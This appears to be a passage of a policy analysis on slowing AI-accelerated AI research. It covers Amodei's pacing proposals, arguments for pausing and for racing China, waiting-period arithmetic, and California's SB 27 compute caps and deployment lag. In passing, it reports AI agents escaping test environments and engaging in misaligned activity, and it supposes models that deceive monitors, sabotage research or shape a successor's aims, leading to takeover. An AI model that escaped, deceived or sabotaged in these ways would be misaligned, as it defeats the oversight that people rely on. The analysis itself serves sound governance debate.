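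Amodei proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access much like an employee's. Anthropic has committed to this regardless of what others do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that this is possible and anyone can verify compliance. Without the evaluators, nobody could tell whether a company was keeping to a limit, though the evaluators wouldn't slow anything down themselves. Amodei put forward more specific limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026).

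### The case for a full stop

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project shares Amodei's worry about speedup and wants a much stronger response. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. Combined with his group's forecast, the argument is:

1. *AI will probably be able to do all of AI research in 2027, and much more capable systems will follow soon afterwards.*
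2. Making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, even if AI helps with the safety research.
3. The US lead over China is nowhere near that long, so the years probably have to come from an international agreement.
4. A pause now would buy time and show China that the US is serious about negotiating.
5. So the US should pause now and try very hard to get an agreement.

Lifland would end the pause if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race. He would then resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race, while trying to slow China down.

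Lifland and Amodei disagree much less about speed than about how long safety work would take. Amodei hopes that a year or two would greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks nobody is that close to knowing how to align a superintelligent system. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable" but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

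Some arguments for stopping AI development don't depend on AI speeding up research. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made one such argument in a 2025 book, and marked its anniversary in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), written with Duncan Sabien. If the book's title is right, superhuman AI would kill everyone whether it arrived in 2027 or 2047, though faster progress would leave less time to prevent it.

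In *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (Olson, 2026), Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson argues that Anthropic should halt only its most advanced research, particularly on agents that could build their own successors. She cites the voluntary moratorium that leading biologists called in 1974 on certain gene-splicing experiments. It shows that scientists can hold back from work they consider dangerous, but those biologists weren't competing for anything like the profits that AI companies are.

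People who want to stop AI development also disagree about whether one company should stop before the others do. The writer Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes campaigning mainly for companies to stop unilaterally, according to *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz thinks people building something that might kill everyone should stop and tell others to stop too.

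*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a more limited version. One leading company would announce that it had stopped capabilities research, define the pause to suit its own teams, and move the affected staff to alignment and products. If the others didn't follow, it would resume. This would limit what the company could lose. But Irving admits that companies would find such a promise hard to act on, because the evidence about whether rivals were following would be ambiguous.

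### The fear of losing a compounding lead

A large speedup can also be a reason to keep going. *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, is an early version of this argument. Spelled out, it says:

1. *Once AI can do AI research, progress feeds on itself, and a small lead can become a very large one.*
2. Superintelligence would give whoever has it a decisive military advantage.
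3. China could become competitive, and it would not slow down just because the US did.
4. So the US must keep its lead.

In the equations for returns to research, whether a lead compounds depends on r. For example, two developers might have the same chips and AI systems that do all their research, with one developer three months ahead. With r = 1.4 and a first doubling of software efficiency that takes six months, as in the earlier example, the leader's software is about 1.4 times as efficient as its rival's at month three and about six times as efficient by month 29. With r = 0.7, the ratio falls over the same period from about 1.45 to 1.2. The lead stays at three months in both cases, but it gives a larger efficiency advantage when progress is accelerating.

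This supports the race argument only if r is above one, which the published estimates leave open. It also assumes that the rival has to rediscover everything. A rival that steals the leader's model can close the gap overnight, however fast the leader was moving.

The same chapter points out that every month of lead matters for safety, because the greatest danger comes when rivals are so close that neither dares to be careful. A lead is therefore valuable partly because it gives a developer time to be careful, and the developer has to decide when to use that time. CA23, a pseudonymous LessWrong writer, thinks Anthropic's real strategy is to race to the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead for alignment research. The writer objects in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) that the company would probably have less than a month of lead left by then.

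A lead in AI models may not bring military dominance either. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage in models would outweigh manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics. He adds that if AI becomes powerful enough to make all of those unimportant, there is little reason to assume the US would still control it.

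Some opponents of a slowdown rely less on the argument that a lead in AI compounds. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues that a country can win by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open models (ones that anyone can download and modify) that everyone else builds on. Leavy thinks Amodei's plan threatens both, because nobody can recall an open model after its release. China already leads in open models, and Alibaba's Qwen had three billion downloads in six months. The concern about open models would remain even if AI never sped up AI research.

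### Whether the US can afford to slow down

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that pacing would make AI safer and asks how much it would set the US back in its competition with China. Parrack argues that the important American lead is in computing power, about nine to one, and that this lead would survive a slowdown. For instance, companies might cap the compute they use for research while continuing to deploy AI.

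A leading US company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes the US company's research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, which implies that the pace rises roughly with the square root of compute. By that formula, the US company could give up about 70% of its research compute and still match the Chinese company's pace.

Compute not spent on research could run AI workers. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and the US has 9. If each spent 0.5 on research, China would have 0.5 left and the US would have 8.5, or 17 times as much. If the US had three companies each spending 0.5, rather than a single project, it would have 15 times as much left as China.

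This reverses the race argument. The more research AI can do, the more a stock of chips is worth, so a large speedup would make the American advantage in chips more valuable and let the US slow down modestly with less risk of losing its lead. In an essay on how the competition might look by 2028, Anthropic also treats compute as the democracies' main advantage, but argues from this that they should keep their lead over China.

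Parrack considers some ways the argument could fail. China might pool its chips while US companies go on dividing theirs, and four Chinese companies of the size Parrack assumes would together have slightly more compute than the leading US company. Export controls might also fail. The US lead would matter little if China can steal American models, but Parrack counts the risk of theft in favour of pacing, because companies need time to improve their security.

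The figures make it plausible that the US could slow down somewhat without falling behind. They don't show that it could stop for years while China continued, which is why Lifland wants an agreement.

### What the two governments said

Trump rejected a slowdown, but he did not base this on any forecast of how fast AI would speed up its own development. On 13 September he told reporters that the US was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He accepted that some regulation was needed, without giving details, and said that unnamed "negative forces" were warning about things that wouldn't happen.

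On 26 September, two days after meeting Xi Jinping in Washington, Trump said the US was "not going to be putting on brakes". According to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), he compared fears about AI to what he considers hoaxes, including global warming, and said he would rather not cooperate with China on the technology because the US was far ahead. His argument therefore assumes only that the race is worth winning and that the danger is low. Evidence about the returns to research would bear on it only indirectly.

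China's foreign ministry made no speedup forecast either. It was responding to Amodei, who had said China would be a grave danger if it took the lead. He had also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026). The phrase "Cold War playbook" came from an editorial in the state-backed Global Times, according to *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

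This shows a difficulty in Amodei's plan, under which China would cooperate on safety while the US restricted China's supply of chips. It doesn't show that China would refuse to slow down. Castillo and Chan also mention a recent article in which the head of China's Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system for managing AI security risks.

### If AI research speeds up only a little

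The simplest argument against pacing accepts nearly everything except the acceleration:

1. *Automation will speed up AI research only modestly, or the gains will soon fade.*
2. Companies and governments will therefore have time to find problems and fix them as they arise.
3. Slowing down would delay useful technology.
4. So pacing is unnecessary and costly.

Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who expect AI to spread over decades, come close to this view. They warned in their 2025 paper that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. They preferred measures that help society withstand accidents and misuse of any kind.

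Their preference is sensible if they are right about the pace, but a modest speedup does not guarantee that people will have enough time. Progress can be too fast for regulators without accelerating. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose at a steady pace from late 2024 to mid-2026, yet OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments in the last months of that period. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents, according to Parrack.

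People can also favour pacing because they want progress to be fast. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up his position as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". For example, Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. If a steadier pace avoided such setbacks, it might not slow progress overall.

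A company that runs 10% below its top speed for a year gives up a little over five weeks of progress. It comes out ahead if the slowdown prevents two months of interruptions, but not if it prevents only two weeks. The case for a mild slowdown is therefore good at a company with OpenAI's recent record, while the case for a long one is much weaker. This argument doesn't depend on whether AI is speeding up research.

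Olson says many businesses would rather have small, cheap models for particular tasks, and have not yet worked out how to fit existing models into their work. She thinks much of the value still to come from AI will come from using the technology of the last two years. If so, companies and their customers would lose less from a slowdown than investors fear, however fast research might otherwise have gone.

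### The charge of self-interest

Most of the people warning about a speedup work for companies that would profit from one. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei sincerely believes what he says but puts Anthropic's business first. Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares, and Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way.

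This argument has some merit. If every company slows down in the same proportion, the leading company stays ahead, and Amodei himself presents this as an advantage of acting together.

Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. Bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires their presence and can impose large fines. An evaluator who has the same skills as the Anthropic employee at the next desk but earns perhaps a fifth as much would eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. Amodei partly answers this by proposing that governments require other frontier companies to accept evaluators, but that requirement wouldn't settle who pays them.

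Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" to act on its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes this and judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't.

The same charge applies to people who want to race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology executives promoted the idea of a contest with China. Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI data company Scale AI, told the incoming president that "America Must Win the AI War", and the investor Marc Andreessen used the threat of Chinese dominance to argue against safety regulation. Both stood to gain financially if American AI companies grew quickly.

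The companies' motives matter because outsiders have to take much of the evidence on trust, including the part of METR's assessment that Anthropic redacted. They are also a good reason to have someone other than the companies decide when a limit applies. But they aren't enough to determine whether AI is speeding up research.

### The premises that decide

This example shows how much depends on safety research. Suppose models would reach a dangerous level of capability in 24 months at the old pace, and researchers need to finish a certain amount of safety work first. The table shows how much time they would have to spare, or how much more they would need.

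| Safety work needed, at the old pace | Nothing speeds up | Capabilities improve twice as fast | Capabilities and safety work both twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 18 months to spare | 6 months to spare | 9 months to spare |
| 18 months | 6 months to spare | 6 months short | 3 months to spare |
| 10 years | 8 years short | 9 years short | 4 years short |

Doubling the pace of capabilities changes the answer only in the middle row. People who think safety needs ten more years should want a long halt even if they expect no speedup, and people who think it needs six months can accept a doubling. A tenfold speedup in capabilities but not safety research would worry everyone, because researchers would have less than two and a half months to solve even the easiest version of the safety problem.

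Faster progress can help if safety work speeds up as much as capabilities do. In the bottom row, it cuts the shortfall from eight years to four. This is the appeal of building more capable AI first and then using it for safety research. But AI seems to help most with work whose results are easy to check, and it is easier to check whether a model solves more programming problems than whether it is hiding its aims. Olson adds that more powerful agents are more likely to deceive people and harder to monitor. Capabilities will therefore probably speed up more than safety, though nobody has measured the difference well.

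How much time a slowdown can gain depends on what rivals do. If China continued at full speed, the US could stop for only about as long as its lead lasted, and a three-month lead wouldn't cover the six-month shortfall in the middle row. If China slowed down too, that limit would disappear. John Strand, who owns a security company, says in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* (2026) that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will do the same. His claim is too strong for a small slowdown, given the American advantage in chips, but about right for a long one.

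Delay also does harm, and people who expect a large speedup should expect it to do more. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If faster research would bring such cures sooner, each month of delay would mean more deaths. A forecast of a large speedup therefore makes AI look both more dangerous and more useful. People who agree on the forecast can still disagree about whether to slow AI development, because they weigh a probable benefit against a possible catastrophe differently.

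### Acting before the speedup is certain

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, without knowing where the edge is. He argues that slowing to 50 isn't enough and that the driver should stop.

The comparison is a good argument against waiting for certainty, because by the time the driver is sure where the edge is, the car may already be over it. But the comparison has only one car, and stopping only makes the driver late. People who fear a rival, or who think delay would lead to deaths, would dispute those assumptions.

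The trade-off can be written as a rule. Let p be the probability of a dangerous acceleration, H the harm it would do, e the share of that harm a slowdown would prevent, and C the cost of slowing down. Then slowing down is worthwhile if

p × e × H > C

Suppose the harm from rapid acceleration would be 20 times the cost of slowing down. If a slowdown would prevent all of the harm, it is worthwhile when p, the probability of rapid acceleration, exceeds 5%. If it would prevent only a quarter, because rivals carried on regardless, p has to exceed 20%. In METR's 2025 pilot survey, the median superforecaster gave a threefold acceleration by 2029 an 8% chance, and the median expert gave it 20%. Using those figures for p, both groups should favour a slowdown that would prevent all of the harm, but neither clearly should favour one that would prevent a quarter. In this example, the disagreement over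 whether rivals would also slow down matters more than the disagreement about speed.

The rule has limits. A slowdown could increase the harm by letting a reckless rival take the lead, and e would then be negative. And if H is human extinction, almost any probability justifies almost any sacrifice, so the decision depends on numbers nobody can estimate well.

A government that waits for an undisputed measurement of the speedup before acting could use up most of the time it has to respond. In Chan and colleagues' model, software progress a year after full automation is only about 2.7 times as fast as today, but it reaches ten times about five months later. Even with access to Anthropic's internal records, METR couldn't measure the speedup there precisely.

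Acting too early also has a drawback, particularly for a country or company that can't count on others to follow, because it can use up its lead only once. If Amodei is right that researchers could have learned little from a pause in 2023, an American pause then would have wasted time that would be more useful now.

This makes the July request easier to justify than any particular slowdown. Developing ways to verify and enforce a limit sacrifices little compared with stopping, uses up none of the lead, and would be useful to Amodei, to Lifland and to a president who changed his mind. It would also make rivals more likely to slow down together, the condition that most increases what a slowdown can achieve. Slowing down now requires more confidence, but Parrack's figures suggest that the US could accept a modest limit on research without giving up its lead, and the incidents of summer 2026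 are a reason to accept one even if the speedup proves smaller than METR thinks. A stop lasting years is much harder to justify, because it requires both that safety work really take that long and that China stop too.

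## Rules that would slow AI's work on AI

Waiting periods restrict which models a company can use for AI research, and caps on research compute restrict how much computing power the research gets. Unlike Anthropic's twofold threshold, neither requires an exact measurement of the speedup, but the time each would gain still depends on how large the speedup is. A waiting period gains little unless new models are much better at research than the ones before them. A compute cap would slow research even if people did all of it.

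### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's November 2026 essay lists five principles for legislation, one of which is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Under this limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable frontier model before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially.

Amodei was looking for a principled limit on the use of AI in AI research. AI companies have used their own models for years on mundane work, such as writing code that filters data. The other extreme would be a model that builds its successor without human involvement or understanding, which he thinks would be dangerous for any company to attempt. With a waiting period, regulators don't have to rule on every use in between, because it covers all capabilities research, but only temporarily. *A 60-day waiting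 period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes his comparison with "a control rod", the part that slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

Under a rule Anthropic has adopted as an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. It can use the model immediately for safety and security work, as Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*. Amodei said the wait might grow over time.

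Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no safety incident caused the delay and that the company would wait longer if its progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

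The delay may set progress back by less than six weeks, because researchers can keep improving their methods before the run starts. Moving staff could have a longer effect. According to Parekh, dozens of technical staff had already left Anthropic's main capabilities teams for alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others were following them. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. A release pause affects customers but doesn't by itself slow AI research, since staff can still use an unreleased model once the 14 days are over.

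### How much time a wait adds

During a waiting period, researchers keep using the previous model, so the wait costs only the difference between the two. Suppose the old model makes research s₁ times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it s₂ times as fast. A wait of w days then lengthens the time to the next model by

extra days = w × (1 − s₁/s₂)

provided the wait ends before the next model is ready.

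The figures in this example are assumptions, not estimates for any company. In the slow case, the old model makes research 2 times as fast as unaided research, the new one makes it 2.5 times as fast, and a new generation arrives every 120 days. Each generation therefore takes 300 days' worth of unaided research. With a 14-day wait, the company does 28 days' worth with the old model during the wait, then needs 108.8 days to do the remaining 272 days' worth with the new one, for a total of 122.8 days.

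In the fast case, research goes 10 times as fast with the old model as it would unaided, and 20 times as fast with the new one. A generation takes 30 days at the faster speed, which is 600 days' worth of unaided research. If the company has to wait 60 days before using the new model, it can do all of that research with the old model during the wait, so the cycle doubles to 60 days.

| Assumed case | Wait | Days added to the cycle | Increase |
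|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: speeds 2 and 2.5, 120-day cycle | 14 days | 2.8 | 2% |
| Slow | 60 days | 12 | 10% |
| Slow | 90 days | 18 | 15% |
| Fast: speeds 10 and 20, 30-day cycle | 14 days | 7 | 23% |
| Fast | 60 days | 30 | 100% |

The size of the speedup matters less here than how much each model improves on the last and how often new ones arrive. If the old model already made research 10 times as fast and the new one made it 11 times as fast, a 14-day wait to use the new model would set research back by little more than a day, because the company would keep the tenfold speedup in the meantime.

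The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, suggested a much longer lag, perhaps nine months. The formula doesn't apply to a lag that long, because researchers would have to use models two or more generations old. If each older generation were slower by the same proportion as before, and every cycle had the same lag, the cycle would grow from 120 to about 170 days in the slow case and from 30 to nearly 130 days in the fast case.

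The group counts this dependence on speed as an advantage. A lag has the most effect if AI research accelerates sharply, which is when the danger is greatest. People who doubt it will accelerate that much should expect the rule to be a small burden. A long lag would also mean that the public got each new model before the company's own research teams did, giving outsiders time to find its problems. And it would delay any chance for a model capable of sabotaging AI research to do so.

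Gould and Bostock tested Amodei's figures in the AI Futures Project's most recent model of how AI progress could speed up. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Both delays are longer than a single wait because the lost time builds up over several generations. They are still much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk. These results come from one model with uncertain inputs, but the delays are short for the same reason as in the example, because the best AI model that researchers may use is only slightly behind the newest.

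### Häggström's objection

Häggström thinks 14 days is so short that the promise is nearly worthless. He calculates that if six more generations of Claude passed before Anthropic could no longer stop its AI, and all progress halted during each wait, the waits would add only 6 × 14 = 84 days. Assuming a complete halt is generous to Amodei, because research would continue with the previous model. If each new model doubled the pace, as in the fast case, six waits would add 42 days, close to Gould and Bostock's 37.

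He also revised his comparison with a driver in fog, and now thinks Amodei is proposing to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, not 50. In the slow case above, a 14-day wait would bring the car down to 88. In the fast case, a 14-day wait would bring it down to 73 and a 60-day wait to 45. Häggström wants the car to stop, so none of these reductions would satisfy him.

Amodei answers that 14 days is a "first small step" and that the law should require the longer wait of every frontier company. Häggström rejects that condition, arguing that people on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever their competitors do.

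Even someone who doesn't share his view of the danger could find 14 days too short. In the slow case, a 90-day wait would set Anthropic back 18 days per generation, less than half of the six weeks it has just given up voluntarily. Competition is therefore a weak reason to stop at 14 days now. It would become a stronger one if models started improving quickly, since the same wait would then set a company back much further. But the rule is meant to slow research in just those conditions, and a company that adopted a long wait while it caused little delay would be under heavy pressure to drop it later. This is a good argument for putting the longer wait into law.

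### California's SB 27

Josh Becker, a California state senator, introduced such a bill, SB 27, on 7 December 2026. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* lists the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, among its sponsors. The same day, state lawmakers also proposed a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

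SB 27's two main limits would start on 1 April 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, describe them as follows:

- A research compute cap would limit the share of a company's computing power that goes to frontier AI research and development. The share includes training, experiments and running AI agents.
- A deployment lag would bar a company from using a new frontier model, or what it generates, to improve frontier AI for a set period. The company could still evaluate the model, sell access to it, train it further and use it for safety and security.

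The lag would start at the last change to the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Each new change would restart the lag, so a company would have to choose between improving the model and using it for research.

The bill as introduced leaves blank the percentage for the cap and the length of the lag, so it could be anything from a formality to the strictest limit on AI development in the United States.

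Both limits would apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 computing operations and that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research, including staff pay and compute, in the previous 12 months. These developers would have to publish monthly reports on what their models can do, how much staff think AI helps them, and how they divide their compute between reducing risk, research and serving customers. From July 2027, the governor's emergency services office could limit the rate of progress in other ways or require a minimum amount of compute for safety.

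In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses the bill but says he would not have endorsed a similar one a year earlier, for fear that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. He now considers that risk worth taking because he thinks full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. His earlier worry is reasonable because the office has broad powers, and using them too aggressively or too cautiously could do serious harm.

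### Why a compute cap works sooner

If AI doesn't help with research, a waiting period before using new models for it won't slow progress. A cap on chips still will, because people also need chips to test their ideas and train models.

Suppose a company uses 60% of its compute for research and the law lowers this to 30%. In Greenblatt's formula, the pace of research is labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If people do all the work, the cap halves experiment compute and leaves labour unchanged, so the pace falls to 0.5^0.45, or 73% of what it was. If AI does all the work, the AI researchers also run on the capped chips, so labour and experiment compute both halve and the pace falls to 50%.

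The table shows how long the same research would take under different caps. The caps and the 60% starting point are assumptions.

| Assumed cap, down from 60% | If people do all the research | If AI does all the research |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.09 times as long | 1.2 times as long |
| 30% | 1.4 times as long | 2 times as long |
| 10% | 2.2 times as long | 6 times as long |

Even with no AI speedup, a 30% cap would therefore slow research more than a 90-day wait does in the slow case. Final training runs would also have to fit under the cap, so a company would have to make them smaller or let them take longer.

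The cap limits research's share of compute, not the amount, so it weakens as a company's total compute grows. Suppose a company's compute grows fourfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's spending does. If the law cut its research share in half, it would be back to its original amount of research compute after six months. It would still be behind where it would have been without the cap, but its research would keep getting faster. A company could also meet the cap by buying more chips for its customers, without cutting its research. Mowshowitz reports that the pseudonymous AI commentator Roon likes other parts of SB 27 but has doubts about fractional caps, and these problems are good reasons for doubt.

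Lifland and colleagues like combining the two limits. The cap would slow companies immediately, while the lag would matter most after AI had taken over the research. They estimate, "quite optimistically", that the bill might gain a year or so.

### Ways around the limits

Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 and have advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project. Their main criticism is that neither limit covers models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, so companies could do their research with smaller models.

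Small models keep getting better as training becomes more efficient. Suppose the lag lets a company use a model trained with 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year, a new model just under the threshold would match a 10^26 model that was a year old. If efficiency improved a hundredfold a year, it would match one that was only six months old. The exemption would therefore weaken the lag most during a fast acceleration, when the lag is supposed to help. Lifland and colleagues think progress is probably already fast enough for new small models to beat the older, larger ones that a lag of several months would allow. They want lawmakers to remove or revise the exemption. Doing so need not burden small companies, because the $1 billion spending test would still exclude them.

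That spending test has a similar weakness because it counts only research on models above the threshold. A company might escape both limits by shifting its spending to smaller models. Companies could also let others do the research. A startup could use a frontier developer's newest model to work on AI without any lag, and the results might reach the developer. The AI Futures Project had suggested in August that companies under such limits should agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on their customers' data.

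Even a company that clearly broke the rules might go unnoticed for a long time. SB 27 requires independent checks of the compute reports only from October 2028, 18 months after the cap would start, and the regulator could not audit companies before then. Each company could also choose how to measure its computing operations, and so pick the method that made its research share look smallest. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, or a percentage of worldwide annual revenue if that is higher, but the bill leaves this percentage blank too.

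For better checks, the AI Futures Project suggests auditors with access much like an employee's, who could see whether chips that a company says are serving customers really are. They would also have to judge whether what AI models were doing counted as AI research. The group thinks this is feasible after some trial and error. AB 1, another California bill introduced on the same day, would put outside evaluators inside frontier companies. If both bills passed and those evaluators could see records of how companies used their chips, they might notice violations well before October 2028.

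The safety exemption is harder to police, since the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. The AI Futures Project has proposed reserving a share of compute for safety research and requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code. A company that used this compute for capabilities would then pay for all of the research but share the benefit with its rivals. But companies might keep their best methods out of their safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful.

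Lifland and colleagues also worry that SB 27 will do too little and start too late. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher is now May 2027, a month after the limits would start. White notes in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January, which leaves less than three months to pass the bill and fill in its blanks. A lag of several months would have hardly any time to work if Kokotajlo is right. If his forecast is two years too early, starting in April matters much less than getting the exemption and the checks right.

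### Tying the limit to risk

Most of the delay from a constant cap comes while AI is still relatively weak. The AI Futures Project thinks the extra time would be more valuable later, when mistakes are more dangerous and models are better at helping with safety research. It would eventually prefer a limit on risk itself. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe, and the company would have to slow down or change its methods to keep that chance below a maximum.

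Such a rule would reward precautions that a cap or a lag would not. A company that caught a model trying to shape its successor's aims could withdraw the model and fix the problem instead of just waiting. Amodei's fifth principle is similar. According to Parekh, it would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

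Nobody knows how to measure the risk of an AI takeover well, which is a problem for rules that limit it. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a limit of about 1% a month for each of three companies. Over 18 months, that would allow a 42% chance that at least one of them causes an irreversible takeover. The group calls even 1% a month enormously high. In the same example, which the group offers despite great uncertainty, assessors put the risk at 75% if AI development went ahead at full speed. Companies would also press assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. A compute cap is cruder but much harder to abuse, because auditors can count chips.

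### Cost and competition

Opponents worry that limits would drive away the investors who pay for AI. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that rapid progress depends on sustained investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably cause an "AI winter", a long period of little funding and slow progress.

The argument is stronger against a pause than against a cap, since a capped company can use the freed chips to serve paying customers. Anthropic's small steps didn't obviously alarm investors. Its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced them, according to The Straits Times. One morning's trading is weak evidence, though, and a cap that cut research compute to a sixth could worry investors who bought shares expecting much better models.

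SB 27's limits would apply only to the largest companies, and smaller rivals could carry on as before. The criticism Mowshowitz expects, that the bill would protect the largest companies from competition, therefore seems wrong. A percentage cap might still favour some large companies over others. A developer with many customers could meet it easily, while one that used nearly all its chips for research might have to leave some idle.

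Competition among American companies is mostly a reason to have a law. White reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke at the bill's launch, said companies skip basic safety practices because none of them is "willing to risk falling behind". A rule that bound all the leading companies would at least reduce their fear of falling behind one another.

A rule requiring a 60-day wait would not bind Chinese developers. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead in capabilities at about four to eight months. On Gould and Bostock's figures, the wait would use up between half and all of that lead by the time superintelligence arrived, if China's progress didn't slow too. The group expects it would slow, because Chinese companies learn much from American research and the outputs of American models. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up even if American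 development stopped completely, and says the United States could speed up again if China came close. The wait therefore seems unlikely to erase the American lead if China depends on American progress as much as the group thinks. If it doesn't, the wait could use up most of the lead in exchange for about four months of extra time.

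## What evidence would narrow the gap

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, held a workshop on how far AI could automate AI research. The participants came from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. According to CSET's January 2026 report, they agreed that AI companies were already using their best models to build better ones, and most expected this to increase. They also broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and that people should prepare for one now.

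Participants disagreed, and those with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to AI that is far better than people at everything, or slower progress that would level off while people were still better at some important things. Both sides wanted more evidence, but CSET doubts that new data will settle the argument in advance.

### Why the same data fit rival views

If AI models are bad at operating a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects slow progress may see this as a sign of limited general intelligence. Someone who expects fast progress may blame the software that connects the model to the computer, and expect a sudden improvement once somebody fixes it. When AI takes over more research tasks, someone who expects slow progress can likewise argue that AI has taken the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, and will soon run out of them.

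Participants also talked past each other because they imagined automation progressing in different ways. In one scenario, which CSET calls the "expanding pie", research keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do, so progress can be very fast while people remain central to it. A rising share of automated tasks is consistent with that scenario, but also with an explosion, a brief acceleration that fizzles out, and a long wait at a single bottleneck.

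People find it harder to explain away a surprise if they wrote down a prediction first. According to 80,000 Hours' *Beyond benchmarks*, Cotra thinks that recording predictions and the reasoning behind them, then checking who was right, might be the most flexible forecasting tool. The Forecasting Research Institute already runs a panel of 100 to 200 experts, economists and superforecasters who predict where AI will be in six months, a year and five years. Such a panel would help most if it predicted measurements on which believers in a large speedup and sceptics expect different results.

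### Changing a team's chips and researchers

The dispute over experiment compute is about how well research labour can replace it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and labour and compare what they achieve. Doing this with human researchers would be expensive, so they suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead.

The table shows a team's research output as a percentage of its output before the change. It uses the constant-elasticity formula from the discussion of compute limits, with equal weights for labour and compute.

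| Elasticity of substitution | A tenth of the compute | A tenth of the compute, ten times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43% | 302% |
| 1 | 32% | 100% |
| 0.83 | 28% | 60% |
| 0.71 | 24% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 20% |

The company would learn little from cutting compute alone, because the predicted fall in output is large in every row. If it raised labour at the same time, the two sides would predict clearly different results. Davidson's range for the elasticity implies that the team would keep between 60% and 100% of its output, while a sceptic who uses the figure from American manufacturing would expect it to keep 39%.

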